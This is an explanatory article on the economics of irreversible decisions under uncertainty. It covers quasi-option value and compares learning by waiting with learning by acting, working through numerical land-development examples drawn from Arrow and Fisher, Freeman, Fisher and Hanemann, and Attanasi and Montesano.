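# Learning by acting and learning by waiting in irreversible decisions

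## Why does the prospect of information usually argue for waiting?

A decision is irreversible when its effects cannot be undone, or would cost too much to undo. Examples include clearing an old forest, flooding a valley behind a dam and buying machinery that has only one use. Irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back as a different kind of forest. These decisions are hardest when their consequences are also uncertain, because a mistake discovered later is hard or impossible to correct. Economists have studied them since the 1970s, both for wild land and other natural resources and for business investment. People who manage fisheries and ecosystems have developed their own work on the related problem of how to act on a system while still learning how it behaves.

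Economists' best-known advice about irreversible decisions is to wait, because better information may arrive. That advice depends on where the information comes from. Sometimes it arrives with time, no matter what anyone does, which is called *learning by waiting*. Sometimes it arrives only if someone takes the uncertain action, or arrives faster if they do, as when an oil company drills a field and finds out what lies under it. This is called *learning by acting*. The case for waiting grew out of models in which all learning happens by waiting.

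### Beliefs and the value of information

In this literature, a *belief* is the set of probabilities that a decision maker assigns to the possible states of the world. Graham-Tomasi (1993) sets out the usual treatment in *Quasi-Option Value*. The decision maker starts with a belief, observes a signal, and revises the belief by Bayes' rule. This means multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of seeing that signal if the state were real, then rescaling the results so they sum to one. Suppose a planner thinks a tract of land is equally likely to be a good or a bad site for development, and a survey gives the right answer three times in four. After a favourable report, the probability of a good site is (1/2 × 3/4) divided by (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4), which is 3/4. After an unfavourable report, it is 1/4.

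Information has value because it can change what somebody does. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, defines the value of perfect information as the average payoff from choosing after learning the truth, minus the average payoff from the best choice without that knowledge. This value is never negative, since the decision maker can ignore the news, and it is zero when no possible news would change the choice. It is also zero after a permanent step, because the planner can no longer act on news that arrives.

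### Wild land over two periods

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in work of the same year, applied this reasoning to conservation. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the model simply. A public planner controls a tract of undeveloped land over two periods, now and later. The planner knows what development would bring now but not what it would bring later. Development is permanent, but land preserved now can still be developed later. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the planner can do no better than to develop all of the tract or none of it. The planner maximizes the expected payoff, so the result does not depend on risk aversion.

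Suppose developing a tract of land earns 3 now. Later it either earns 4 or loses 8, with equal probability. Preserved land earns nothing in either period, and later payoffs count as much as current ones.

Suppose no information will arrive before the later period. Developing now is worth 3 + (1/2 × 4) − (1/2 × 8) = 1. If the planner preserves now, the later options are to develop, which loses 2 on average, or to preserve again, which yields 0. Preserving now is therefore worth 0, and the planner should develop now.

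Now suppose the planner will learn the truth before the later period. A planner who has preserved the land will develop it if the news is good and leave it alone if the news is bad, so preserving now is worth (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 0) = 2. Developing now is still worth 1, because the planner cannot use the news once the land is under development, so preserving is now the better choice.

| | Develop now | Preserve now |
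|---|---|---|
| No information before the later period | 1 | 0 |
| Truth arrives before the later period | 1 | 2 |

Only one entry changes, and Fisher and Hanemann's proof essentially shows that this holds in general. Write *b* for the uncertain later benefit of development. Without information, preserving now is worth the larger of 0 and the average of *b*. With information, it is worth the average of the larger of 0 and *b*. The average of the maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the prospect of information can raise the value of preserving but cannot change the value of developing. Economists call this tilt towards the choice that keeps more options open the *irreversibility effect*.

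The planner can do the same sum by comparing what waiting loses with what it saves. Waiting gives up the 3 that the tract would earn now, but it avoids a one-half chance of losing 8, which saves 4 on average. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states this comparison as a rule for firms, under which a firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. Here deferring costs 3 and the information is worth 4, so the planner waits.

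The result requires irreversibility as well as uncertainty and learning. If the planner could restore the land at no cost, the best plan would be to develop at once, collect 3, and then keep the development after good news or undo it after bad news. This plan would be worth 5 on average, while waiting would still be worth only 2.

The case for waiting also requires information good enough to act on. Suppose the planner would get the survey that is right three times in four instead of the certain truth. After a favourable report, developing later is worth (3/4 × 4) − (1/4 × 8) = 1 on average, and after an unfavourable report the planner preserves. Favourable reports come half the time, so waiting is worth one half, less than the 1 from developing now. The survey would have to be right more than five times in six for waiting to be better. A survey that is right two times in three or less would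 be worth nothing, because even after a favourable report, development would have no expected gain.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher used the term *quasi-option value* for the advantage that preservation gains from the prospect of learning. Most later writers define it as the value of preserving now if information will arrive, minus the value of preserving now if it will not. For the example tract, it is 2 − 0 = 2. The gain is conditional on not having taken the irreversible action.

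Quasi-option value can be read as a charge on development. Graham-Tomasi describes a shadow tax that would lead a planner who ignored learning to the right decision. Without information, developing the example tract is worthwhile if it earns more than 2 now, enough to cover the average later loss. With information coming, it has to earn more than 4. The difference of 2 is the quasi-option value.

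Developing now can still be the better choice. If the tract earned 5 now and nothing else changed, developing now would be worth 3 and waiting 2, so the planner should build, even though quasi-option value would still be 2. Some writers had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives independently of the decision. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-option value* (1987) that this confuses it with the net benefit of preservation. Here that net benefit is 2 − 3 = −1, and quasi-option value is one positive part of it.

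Under the full rule in *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), a planner should act now only if the project's ordinary net present value, calculated as if the choice were now or never, exceeds the quasi-option value plus what Traeger calls the simple option value. The simple option value is the value of being able to carry out the project later even if no new information arrives. It is zero for the example tract, because developing later without information loses money on average. It is positive for projects that would still be profitable on average after a delay, and leaving it out for those projects makes acting now look better than it is.

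Authors define "option value" differently, so their figures need checking against their definitions. For the original tract, which earns 3 now, Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the standard concept in the study of business investment, is 1. This is the difference between the best plan with learning and the freedom to postpone (2) and the best plan when the choice is now or never (1). The final formula in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, also gives 1, because it subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments. When the tract earns 5 now, Dixit and Pindyck's measure falls to 0 and the OECD's formula gives 2 − 3 = −1, while Traeger's and Fisher and Hanemann's measure is 2 in both cases. In the original case, the planner's total gain from being able to wait and learn is 1, while the correction to apply when comparing development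 with preservation is 2. Here, "quasi-option value" always means that correction.

The size of the correction in practice is much less clear than its sign. Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case involving a perennial wild relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders might use to produce cheaper corn. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any later benefit and a 90 percent chance that developing it would. Expected later benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, and quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. Development should therefore go ahead only if its current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored learning would accept any positive margin. The ranges behind these figures are assumptions, so the case illustrates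 the calculation but provides little evidence about real habitats.

Applied estimates are scarce, according to the OECD. It cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Careful treatment of option value therefore would not make up for errors in valuation.

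### Conditions on the irreversibility effect

The effect holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the one above. Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that a planner who would decline the irreversible option when expecting poor information would also decline it when expecting better information. He found that the effect can fail when people choose how much to commit, even if all the information comes with time rather than from acting.

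One of Epstein's examples is a saver who divides wealth between spending now and spending in two later periods, and who will learn something about the return on savings before the middle period. Money spent now cannot be recovered. Better information encourages saving because whatever is left can be invested more wisely, but it also encourages spending now because it makes the future more comfortable. Which effect is stronger depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly the saver dislikes proportional gambles with wealth. The prospect of information raises saving if this measure is below 1, lowers saving if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. A firm that must order machines before it hires workers faces a similar ambiguity. If it expects to learn more about prices, it orders fewer machines when labour can easily replace them and more when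 it cannot.

The importance of these exceptions is disputed. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that economists had read too much into them. On their analysis, several conditions that earlier authors had presented as necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold even when one of them fails. They also revisit the firm ordering machines and conclude that the effect holds there under a less restrictive definition of flexibility. They concede two real violations, which they call special and "probably not empirically important". For partial commitments, it is sensible to check the model at hand before assuming that more information means more caution.

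Waiting is no longer the flexible choice when doing nothing is also hard to reverse. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and neither can the chance to prevent warming that builds up during a delay. The planner then has to weigh one irreversibility against the other.

### Time, research and the action itself

The land model assumes that what the planner learns does not depend on how much land the planner develops, an assumption Fisher and Hanemann flag as very important. They defend it by pointing to what the planner is uncertain about, such as the value of a species living on the tract. The planner would learn that value from research into the species' medicinal or other properties, not from bulldozing its habitat. The defence is reasonable for that case, but it treats time and research as one source of information, and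 they differ for a decision maker.

Simply waiting can bring news of prices, demand and discoveries made elsewhere, with no drawback except the delay, but it may also bring nothing. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, account for this by assuming that information arrives only with probability *q*. On the example tract, waiting is then worth 2*q*, which is more than the value of developing now only if *q* is above one half.

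Someone must decide to do research and pay for it. If a study that settles the question costs the planner *c*, preserving the example tract and commissioning the study is worth 2 − *c*, so the case for waiting holds as long as *c* is less than 1. Some research also requires the land to be intact. In the maize case, breeders would have poorer prospects with a single specimen than with a living population, which strengthens the argument for preserving the habitat.

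The irreversible action can itself be the source of information. In an example from Attanasi and Montesano, drilling a deeper oil well makes the driller more likely to find out whether a field is there. In another, felling a few trees in a forest reveals little about whether a species will die out, and felling many reveals more. If development is the only way to learn, preserving the example tract teaches nothing and is again worth 0, compared with 1 for developing it. Freeman and, separately, Miller and Lad showed in 1984 that it can then be best to develop at least a little. In practice a decision maker may draw on all of these sources at once, and the reliability of advice to wait depends on the estimate of what information will arrive without acting.

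Economists and resource managers use *passive* and *active* differently to describe learning. Economists call learning passive when the information arrives whatever one does, and active when the information depends on the action. They call the first kind of information exogenous or independent, and the second endogenous or dependent. In *passive adaptive management*, a fishery manager sets the catch that looks best on current estimates, watches what happens to the stock, and updates the estimates. In *active adaptive management*, the manager chooses the catch partly to learn more about the stock. Both managers learn from the effects of fishing, so an economist would count both as learning by acting.

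## Can learning turn the case for waiting into a case for acting?

Two articles in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* challenged the land model's assumption about where information comes from. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and then Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, argued that it can be best to develop a little right away if that is the only way to learn the consequences of development. Fisher and Hanemann circulated a reply in July 1985 and published it in 1987. They accepted this logic but doubted that it applied to many environmental decisions. They also corrected a mistake in Freeman's account of learning by waiting.

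### A sliver of development

Freeman kept Arrow and Fisher's two periods but changed the *information production function*, which determines how much a planner learns from a given amount of development. Under his rule, a planner learns everything before the second period by developing any amount, and learns nothing without development.

Suppose the planner applies that rule to the tract that earns 3 now if fully developed and later either earns 4 or loses 8, with equal probability. The planner develops a small share *e* now, which earns 3*e*. If the news is good, the planner develops the rest, and the whole tract earns 4. If the news is bad, the planner preserves the rest and loses 8 only on the developed share. The plan is worth 3*e* + (1/2 × 4) − (1/2 × 8*e*) = 2 − *e*. With one percent of the land developed first, the plan is worth 1.99, compared with 1 for developing everything now and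 0 for preserving everything.

Now suppose the tract would earn only 1 in the first period, with the later outcomes unchanged. A planner who expects no information should preserve it, because developing everything is worth 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. Developing only the sliver is worth *e* + 2 − 4*e* = 2 − 3*e*, or 1.97 when *e* is one percent. The planner should therefore develop a little of the tract, even though it looks like a bad investment.

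The table gives the best choice and its value for these two tracts and for one that earns 5 now.

| Gain now from developing everything | No information | Truth arrives with time | Truth comes only from developing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserve: 0 | Preserve and wait: 2 | Develop a sliver: 2 − 3*e* |
| 3 | Develop everything: 1 | Preserve and wait: 2 | Develop a sliver: 2 − *e* |
| 5 | Develop everything: 3 | Develop everything: 3 | Develop everything: 3 |

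Learning by acting reverses the advice to preserve if the comparison is with a planner who can learn by waiting, since developing a sliver replaces complete preservation in the first two rows. Compared with a planner who expects no information, the effect depends on the tract. The prospect of learning by acting leads to a little development on the tract that earns 1, but it cuts development from the whole tract to a sliver on the tract that earns 3. Both planners who can learn leave almost all the land alone at first.

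The bottom row follows from comparing the gain and loss on each unit of land developed before the truth is known. The unit earns its first-period gain but carries an average later loss of 4, half of the possible loss of 8. The planner should therefore develop everything if the gain is above 4, and only as much as is needed to learn the truth if it is below 4. Attanasi and Montesano report the same result for Freeman's model in general, where complete preservation is never best and the planner chooses either full development or the smallest possible amount. A planner who can learn by waiting should also stop waiting at a gain of 4, so having to learn by developing instead does not make full development more attractive.

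### Beliefs that move only after action

Miller and Lad took a Bayesian approach, in which the planner revises a belief after each signal. In the models that favour waiting, the likelihood of each signal in each state is the same whatever the planner does with the land. Graham-Tomasi credits Miller and Lad with the point that the amount learned may depend on how much of the resource the planner uses, in which case the likelihoods depend on the action.

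Suppose that a small amount of development gives a report that is right with probability *a*, and that preservation gives a report no better than a coin toss. The planner starts with a probability of 1/2 that the site is good, and preservation leaves it there. Development changes it to *a* after a favourable report and to 1 − *a* after an unfavourable one. The two reports are equally likely, so the updated probability still averages 1/2. The planner therefore has no reason to expect good news from the test, which is valuable only because the planner can respond to the report. Freeman's rule is the special case in which *a* is 1.

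A moderately reliable test can add development on one tract without preventing any on the other. If *a* is 3/4, a very small test is worth about 1/2, the same as waiting for an equally reliable survey. That justifies the test on the tract that earns 1 now, where the alternative is worth 0, but not on the tract that earns 3 now, where developing everything is worth 1. The test has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to add development on the first tract, and more than five-sixths of the time to reduce it on the second.

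Attanasi and Montesano also report Miller and Lad's explanation that option value comes from the flexibility of taking a decision in steps when information may arrive between them. Irreversibility explains only the "quasi" in "quasi-option value", since the value vanishes once the planner has developed everything. With certain news, information adds 2(1 − *e*) to the value of developing a share *e*, because the planner can use the news only on the undeveloped remainder. Developing a sliver is therefore similar to waiting, since it keeps nearly all of the flexibility.

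### Freeman's mistake about waiting

Freeman also discussed information that arrives with time, but there he confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, as described earlier. Fisher and Hanemann traced the mistake to his formula, which subtracts the value of developing everything instead of the value of preserving without information.

The two quantities can also have opposite signs on a tract that fits Freeman's assumption that later development pays on average. Suppose a tract earns 3 now and later either earns 4 or loses 2, with equal probability. Developing the whole tract now is worth 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4. Preserving it is worth 2 if the planner will learn the later payoff before deciding again, and 1 if not, since the planner would then develop anyway. The net benefit of preservation is 2 − 4 = −2, so the planner should develop now. Quasi-option value is 2 − 1 = 1,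 the average loss the planner avoids by learning the payoff before developing.

The correction does not affect Freeman's argument about learning by acting. He restated it in a late 1984 conference paper, included in the working-paper collection *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks* (Smith, Desvousges and Freeman 1985). He wrote that if development is the source of information, it has a positive quasi-option value, or equivalently, preservation has a negative one. Under the definition used here, the quasi-option value of preserving is zero in that case, because a planner who waits learns nothing. Fisher and Hanemann assigned the smallest feasible development its own quasi-option value, equal to 2 − 2*e* for the original tract. These differences in definition don't change the decision as long as the analyst compares all three plans.

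An analyst can easily leave out the small test. The OECD guide defines quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For the tract that earns 1 now, an analyst using that definition would correctly find that delay provides no information. If the analyst then compared only full development, worth −1, with preservation, worth 0, they would miss the better plan. Freeman and his critics agreed that quasi-option value results from a properly structured decision analysis and cannot be estimated separately and fed into one. Here that means including the small test among the options from the start.

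### Is development the only way to find out?

Fisher and Hanemann argued that the practical importance of the 1984 result depends on two empirical questions. One is whether the planner can get the information only by developing. They accepted that this is likely for oil off the coast of California, where exploratory drilling may be the only way to find out whether the offshore structures hold commercial quantities. By contrast, they considered research on the medicinal properties of native plants independent of the development decision, even though someone has to organize and pay for it.

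Whether developing a small part of a tract can resolve the uncertainty depends on what is uncertain, and the answer can differ between two tracts with the same net payoffs. Suppose the example's later payoffs of 4 and −8 are the benefits of development minus those of preservation. On one tract, the preserved land is worth 8 for certain, and the oil beneath it is worth either 12 or nothing, so the net payoff is 12 − 8 = 4 or 0 − 8 = −8. On the other, buildings are worth 4 for certain, and a plant living there is worth either 12 or nothing, so the net payoff is 4 − 0 = 4 or 4 − 12 = −8. Drilling a small part of the first tract can reveal whether the oil is valuable, but building on a small part of the second shows the value of buildings, which the planner already knows.

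Where developing some of the land and doing a study would both reveal the truth, the planner should choose whichever reduces the plan's value less. Suppose a test must develop a tenth of the land. It reduces the value by 0.1 on the tract that earns 3 now and by 0.3 on the tract that earns 1, because lower current earnings compensate less for the risk of a later loss. A study that provides the same information and reduces the value by 0.2 is therefore better on the poorer tract and worse on the richer one. Research can thus displace development even when development would be informative.

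Fisher and Hanemann considered an objection to this separation. A proposal to develop a tract may arouse public interest and so prompt research on the land's value if preserved. They replied that the information comes from the research, which can go ahead without the development. They seem right that the land need not be developed, but an agency that waits without either proposing a project or funding a study may learn very little.

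They also believed that independent learning was "often the more relevant concept", because in many of the decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, the main uncertainty was about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation. They gave examples but did not count cases. The decisions they considered came from a literature about whether to preserve wild land, where uncertainty about the benefits of preservation is most likely to dominate. Their judgment is plausible for that literature but less informative about irreversible decisions in general.

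Freeman's conference paper shows that little of the dispute was about principle. He recommended waiting and doing research when the uncertainty is about the benefits of preservation, and a little development when it is about the returns or investment costs of development. He objected to using quasi-option value as a one-sided argument for slower development, and suspected that economists had "discovered" it while looking for further benefits of preservation to include in their calculations. He acknowledged that this charge could also apply to him.

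### How much development does the answer require?

Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much the planner has to develop to get the information. Freeman assumes that any amount is enough, which makes the test almost free. Suppose instead that the planner learns nothing until a share *m* of the tract has been developed, and learns everything at that point. The test is then worth 2 − *m* on the tract that earns 3 now and 2 − 3*m* on the tract that earns 1.

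If *m* is one half, the test is worth 1.5 on the first tract and 0.5 on the second, and it is still the best plan on both. If *m* is three quarters, the test is worth 1.25 on the first tract and still beats developing everything, but the planner now develops most of the land to learn whether to develop the rest. On the second tract it is worth −0.25, so the planner should preserve the land. The test breaks even there when *m* is two thirds.

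In the extreme case, the planner must develop the whole tract or none of it. Developing it leaves no land on which to use the information, so the case for testing disappears even if the project is highly informative. Attanasi and Montesano note that Henry's original model treated development as indivisible in this way, which is a reasonable description of flooding a valley behind a dam. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the policy implications depend on how quickly the returns to further testing diminish. When a larger test provides more information, a scale between the minimum and the whole tract can be best, and Attanasi and Montesano's *testing value* measures what the planner gains from that possibility.

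Acreage can be a poor measure of *m*, the share of the land's future benefits that the test puts at risk. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, point out that the rules for American wilderness areas generally forbid even building roads, and that mining near a national park can spoil the scenery inside it. An exploratory site that occupies one percent of a wilderness may therefore use up much more than one percent of what people value there.

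The test results also have to arrive before the later decision, as they always do in the two-period model. *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (2019) studies actions that generate information gradually. It starts from the same trade-off, in which a decision maker should postpone when uncertainty resolves by itself but may want to act sooner when acting speeds up learning. In the tract example, suppose the sliver reveals the truth in time only with some probability. On the tract that earns 3 now, this probability has to exceed about one half for a very small test to beat full development. On the tract that earns 1, any positive probability is enough if the test is small enough. Slow news, like unreliable news, therefore weakens the case for holding back on the better tract before it removes the case for a small test on the poorer one.

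### Wilderness, wild plants and forests

Exploration for oil and minerals is the clearest environmental case for learning by acting. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil in wilderness, where learning more about the stock requires some development. According to Fisher and Krutilla, the US Wilderness Act of 1964 left protected areas open to mineral exploration for two decades as a compromise to secure its passage, and companies pressed hard to enter as the period neared its end in 1983.

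Only drilling can reveal the oil, but that does not determine when to drill. Fisher and Krutilla describe the Overthrust Belt of the Rocky Mountains, where better drilling technology had brought new formations within reach. Existing wilderness areas and recommended additions overlapped only about 5 percent of the belt. Fisher and Krutilla thought the rest of the belt and other promising public lands could sustain a prudent level of exploration for a very long time. Drilling outside the wilderness would not have shown exactly what lay beneath it, but it meant that less would be lost by waiting to find out.

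For wild species, the prospect of learning mostly favors waiting. Fisher and Krutilla note that most endangered species are still undiscovered and live in tropical moist forests, so clearing the land may destroy a plant before anyone knows it exists. The wild perennial maize discussed earlier was found in an area slated for development. They calculated that a successful perennial hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year, based on savings of about $150 per hectare in seed and preparation costs on 28 million hectares. They call the figure highly conjectural, but it illustrates how large a benefit research might reveal and early clearing might remove. Graham-Tomasi adds that in many circumstances people learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the ordinary case for waiting.

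However, the division between uncertain returns and uncertain environmental costs is too simple for some questions. A forest manager can study what a species is worth through laboratory and field research. Research on intact forest may also partly show how much felling the species can survive, but the species' response is a consequence of felling, as in Attanasi and Montesano's forest example. Freeman's argument then applies to an environmental cost, and the manager has to decide whether the information is worth the loss of trees.

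## How large should a test be when a bigger test teaches more?

Under Freeman's rule the smallest test reveals everything, so the planner never has to decide how large to make it. But a bigger test often teaches more, as in the earlier examples of drilling a well and felling trees. In 2010 Attanasi and Montesano modelled such cases by adding learning by acting to Arrow and Fisher's land problem. Their 2011 paper, *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, revised the model and reversed two of its results.

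### A chance of learning that grows with the test

In the model, the planner learns either the whole truth before the later period or nothing. The chance of learning it is *q* + *λs*, where *q* is the chance of learning it by waiting alone, *s* is the share of the land developed now, and *λ* is how much developing the whole tract would add to the chance. If *q* is 1/2 and *λ* is 1/3, the chance is 1/2 if the planner preserves all the land, 2/3 if the planner develops half of it, and 5/6 if the planner develops all of it. But developing all of it leaves no land on which to use what the planner learns.

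The 2011 version derives this rule as an approximation. It starts from any smooth rule in which more development never makes learning less likely, and it imposes two conditions. A planner who develops nothing learns with probability *q*, and development adds nothing when *q* is 1. Keeping only terms up to second order gives *q* + *β*(1 − *q*)*s*, so *λ* is *β*(1 − *q*). Here 1 − *q* is the probability that the planner doesn't learn by waiting, and *β* is the probability that developing the whole tract then provides the information. A curved rule, in which developing the first acres raises the chance of learning more than developing later ones, can meet the same two conditions, but it needs the higher-order terms that the approximation drops. Real wells or forests may not follow the straight line.

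### Waiting value and testing value

Consider a tract that earns *x* now if the planner develops all of it, and later either earns 2 or loses 1, with equal probability. Preserved land earns nothing. Unlike the tracts in the earlier examples, this one is worth developing later even without news, because its later payoff averages 1/2. A plan that develops a share *s* now is worth

*xs* + 1/2 + (1 − *s*)(*q* + *λs*)/2.

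The first term is what the test earns now, and the second is the average later payoff if the planner eventually develops the whole tract. The third is the value of news. Half the time the news is bad, and the planner then avoids a loss of 1 on each unit of land kept.

Attanasi and Montesano's *waiting value* is the gain from information that may come with time. It equals the value of the best plan when the planner can learn only by waiting, minus the value of the best plan when no news will come. *Testing value* is the further gain from being able to learn by acting as well. It equals the value of the best plan with both kinds of learning, minus the value of the best plan with learning only by waiting. Adding the two cancels the value of the waiting-only plan and gives the total value of information.

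The table shows this calculation for *q* = 1/2 and *λ* = 1/3, for one tract that earns 0.1 now and another that earns 0.3.

| | Earns 0.1 now | Earns 0.3 now |
|---|---|---|
| Develop everything now | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Preserve everything and wait | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best test | 0.7504 | 0.8204 |
| Share preserved in the best test | 95% | 35% |
| Waiting value | 0.15 | 0 |
| Testing value | 0.0004 | 0.0204 |

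A planner who can only wait should preserve all of the tract that earns 0.1 and develop all of the tract that earns 0.3. A planner who can also test should develop 5 percent of the first tract and preserve 35 percent of the second. The option to test therefore increases development on the first tract and reduces it on the second.

On the first tract the test adds less than a thousandth to the value of the plan, so a planner who ignored it would lose almost nothing, but on the second tract it accounts for the whole value of information. The planner later develops the 35 percent kept open unless bad news arrives, which happens about 36 percent of the time, so on average about an eighth of the tract stays undeveloped.

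Attanasi and Montesano show that waiting value never exceeds quasi-option value. The two are equal only when the planner would preserve the land in both periods even without news.

### Why testing saves land on one tract and uses it on the other

For tracts with these later payoffs, the best share to develop now is

*s* = 1/2 + (*x* − *q*/2)/*λ*,

with everything developed if the formula gives more than 1 and nothing if it gives less than 0. The term *q*/2 is what waiting gains on each unit of land, and here it is 0.25. A planner who can only wait compares *x* with 0.25 and switches from preserving everything to developing everything when *x* passes it. A planner who can test moves gradually, from preserving everything when *x* is below about 0.08 to developing everything when it is above about 0.42. Between those points the planner who can test preserves less than the other if *x* is under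 0.25 and more if it is over 0.25.

The gain or loss from developing slightly more land explains the two directions. Suppose the planner starts with the tract that earns 0.1 fully preserved and develops one small plot. Per unit of land, the planner earns 0.1 and gives up the 0.25 that waiting would have gained. Developing the plot also raises the chance of learning the truth about the rest of the tract, which is worth 0.167. The net gain is about 0.017 per unit, and it disappears once 5 percent of the land is developed.

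Suppose the planner develops all of the tract that earns 0.3 except one small plot. Keeping that plot back gives up 0.3 per unit of land. But with nearly everything else developed, the chance of learning the truth is almost five in six, so the plot is worth 0.417 per unit as land on which to act on the news. A planner who can learn only by waiting would value it at 0.25 and so would not keep it. As the planner keeps back more land, the chance of learning falls, and keeping back more stops adding value at 35 percent of the tract.

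Testing is most valuable when *x* equals *q*/2, where waiting is as good as developing all the land. The best test then uses half the land and adds *λ*/8, or about 0.042 in this example.

### When time teaches nothing

If *q* is 0, *λ* is 1/2 and the tract earns 0.1 now, the formula gives *s* = 0.7. The best plan is to develop 70 percent of the land and preserve 30 percent. This plan is worth 0.6225, compared with 0.6 for developing everything.

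Full preservation is worth only 0.5 here, and it can never be best on such a tract. A planner who preserves everything learns nothing and, because later development is profitable on average, would then develop the whole tract anyway, having only given up the current earnings. The planner should also preserve no more than half of the land. The value of news is proportional to the chance of getting it times the land left to use it on, which is *s*(1 − *s*) times a constant. That product is highest at one half, and any current earnings push the best test above that.

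Full preservation can still be best when later development loses money on average. The earlier tract earns 1 now and later either earns 4 or loses 8, and the planner should preserve all of it if *λ* is one half or less. Freeman's conclusion that some development is always worthwhile therefore depends on his rule. Under the straight-line rule, a tiny test gives a tiny chance of learning anything, and the expected loss on the land it uses can outweigh the value of that chance.

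Learning by acting can also lead a planner to preserve less than one who expects no information. If *λ* is 1 on that same tract, the planner should develop a quarter of it, whereas a planner who expects no information should preserve all of it. Attanasi and Montesano show that this cannot happen if *q* is at least as large as *λ*.

### How the two kinds of learning interact

The 2010 paper claimed that testing value can fall as development becomes more informative. It argued that when current earnings from development are low, a higher *λ* tempts the planner to develop land that would be better preserved. The 2011 version withdraws this claim, and the formulas in the 2010 paper already contradict it. On the tract that earns 0.1, raising *λ* from 1/3 to 0.4 increases the best test from 5 to 12.5 percent of the land and raises testing value from 0.0004 to about 0.003. The planner preserves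 less land but cannot be worse off, because the same 5 percent test would now reveal the truth more often.

The 2010 paper also claimed that testing value always rises with *q*, the chance of learning by waiting. The revision finds that this holds only where testing means preserving more. With *λ* at 1/3, testing value on the tract that earns 0.3 rises from about 0.007 at *q* = 0.4 to 0.020 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.042 at *q* = 0.6. Above 0.6 it falls, because waiting alone is then better than developing everything. On the tract that earns 0.1, testing value peaks at *q* = 0.2 and reaches zero when *q* is a little above 0.53.

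The two kinds of learning can reinforce each other. On the tract that earns 0.3, neither a half chance of news arriving with time nor a *λ* of 1/3 is worth anything by itself, because the planner would still develop everything. Together they are worth 0.02, because the combined chance of news is high enough to justify keeping some land back.

From this, Attanasi and Montesano conclude that planners should take learning by acting more seriously as a way to save land where much independent research is already under way. They suggest applying it to shale gas, since both the size of the supply and the damage from extraction are uncertain. They also suggest a holiday village, where researchers can interview residents and potential visitors but would learn faster from a larger village. Their advice holds only for projects whose current earnings are high enough that a planner who could learn only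 by waiting would develop all the land. If research makes *q* high enough to justify waiting, adding a test uses up land that the planner would otherwise have left alone. Neither version of the paper estimates *q* or *λ* for a real project, so it is hard to say which situation is more common.

### The shape of the information production function

The best size of a test depends heavily on how quickly learning increases with scale. The earlier tracts, which later earn 4 or lose 8, illustrate this. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing and that developing the whole tract would reveal for certain which outcome will occur. If *P* is the chance that a test on a fraction *s* of the tract reveals the outcome, and *g* is what full development earns now, the plan is worth (*g* − 2)*s* + 2*P*(1 − *s*). The table gives the best test and its value under five rules for how *P* depends on *s*.

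| How learning grows with the share developed | Tract that earns 1 now | Tract that earns 3 now |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount reveals the truth (Freeman) | Sliver: just under 2 | Sliver: just under 2 |
| *P* is the square root of the share (diminishing returns) | 19%: 0.52 | 59%: 1.22 |
| *P* equals the share (straight line) | 25%: 0.125 | 75%: 1.125 |
| *P* is the square of the share (increasing returns) | No test: 0 | 86%: 1.07 |
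| A report grows steadily more reliable | No test: 0 | 83%: 1.08 |

Under the square-root rule, developing 1 percent of the land gives a 10 percent chance of learning the truth, and developing a quarter gives a 50 percent chance. This is the kind of case Fisher and Hanemann had in mind, and an intermediate test is best on both tracts. Partial development can also be best without diminishing returns in learning. Under a straight-line rule, each additional acre adds as much to the chance of learning the truth as the last, but the planner still stops part-way because developing more leaves less land on which to use the answer.

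The difference in value is more striking than the difference in size. On the tract that earns 3 now, replacing Freeman's rule with the straight line cuts the gain over developing everything from nearly 1 to 0.125. A planner who assumes that a pilot will settle the question, when a test provides more information as it grows, will choose a test that is much too small and greatly overestimate its value.

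The last row drops the assumption that the planner learns everything or nothing. Instead, the test always produces a report, whose chance of being right rises steadily from one half when no land is developed to certainty when all of it is. As with the survey discussed earlier, the report is useful only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, so a test on less than a third of the land is useless. Under this assumption, the planner should not test the poorer tract at all. Small amounts of information are often worthless, but this problem does not appear in the model of Attanasi and Montesano because even a tiny test has some chance of revealing the whole truth.

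### Where the simplifications matter

Benefits here are proportional to the area developed, as in the original land model, so partial development is a clear sign of testing. If the first preserved acres are worth more than later ones, partial development can be best even if it teaches nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about option value must change once the planner can choose any level of development.

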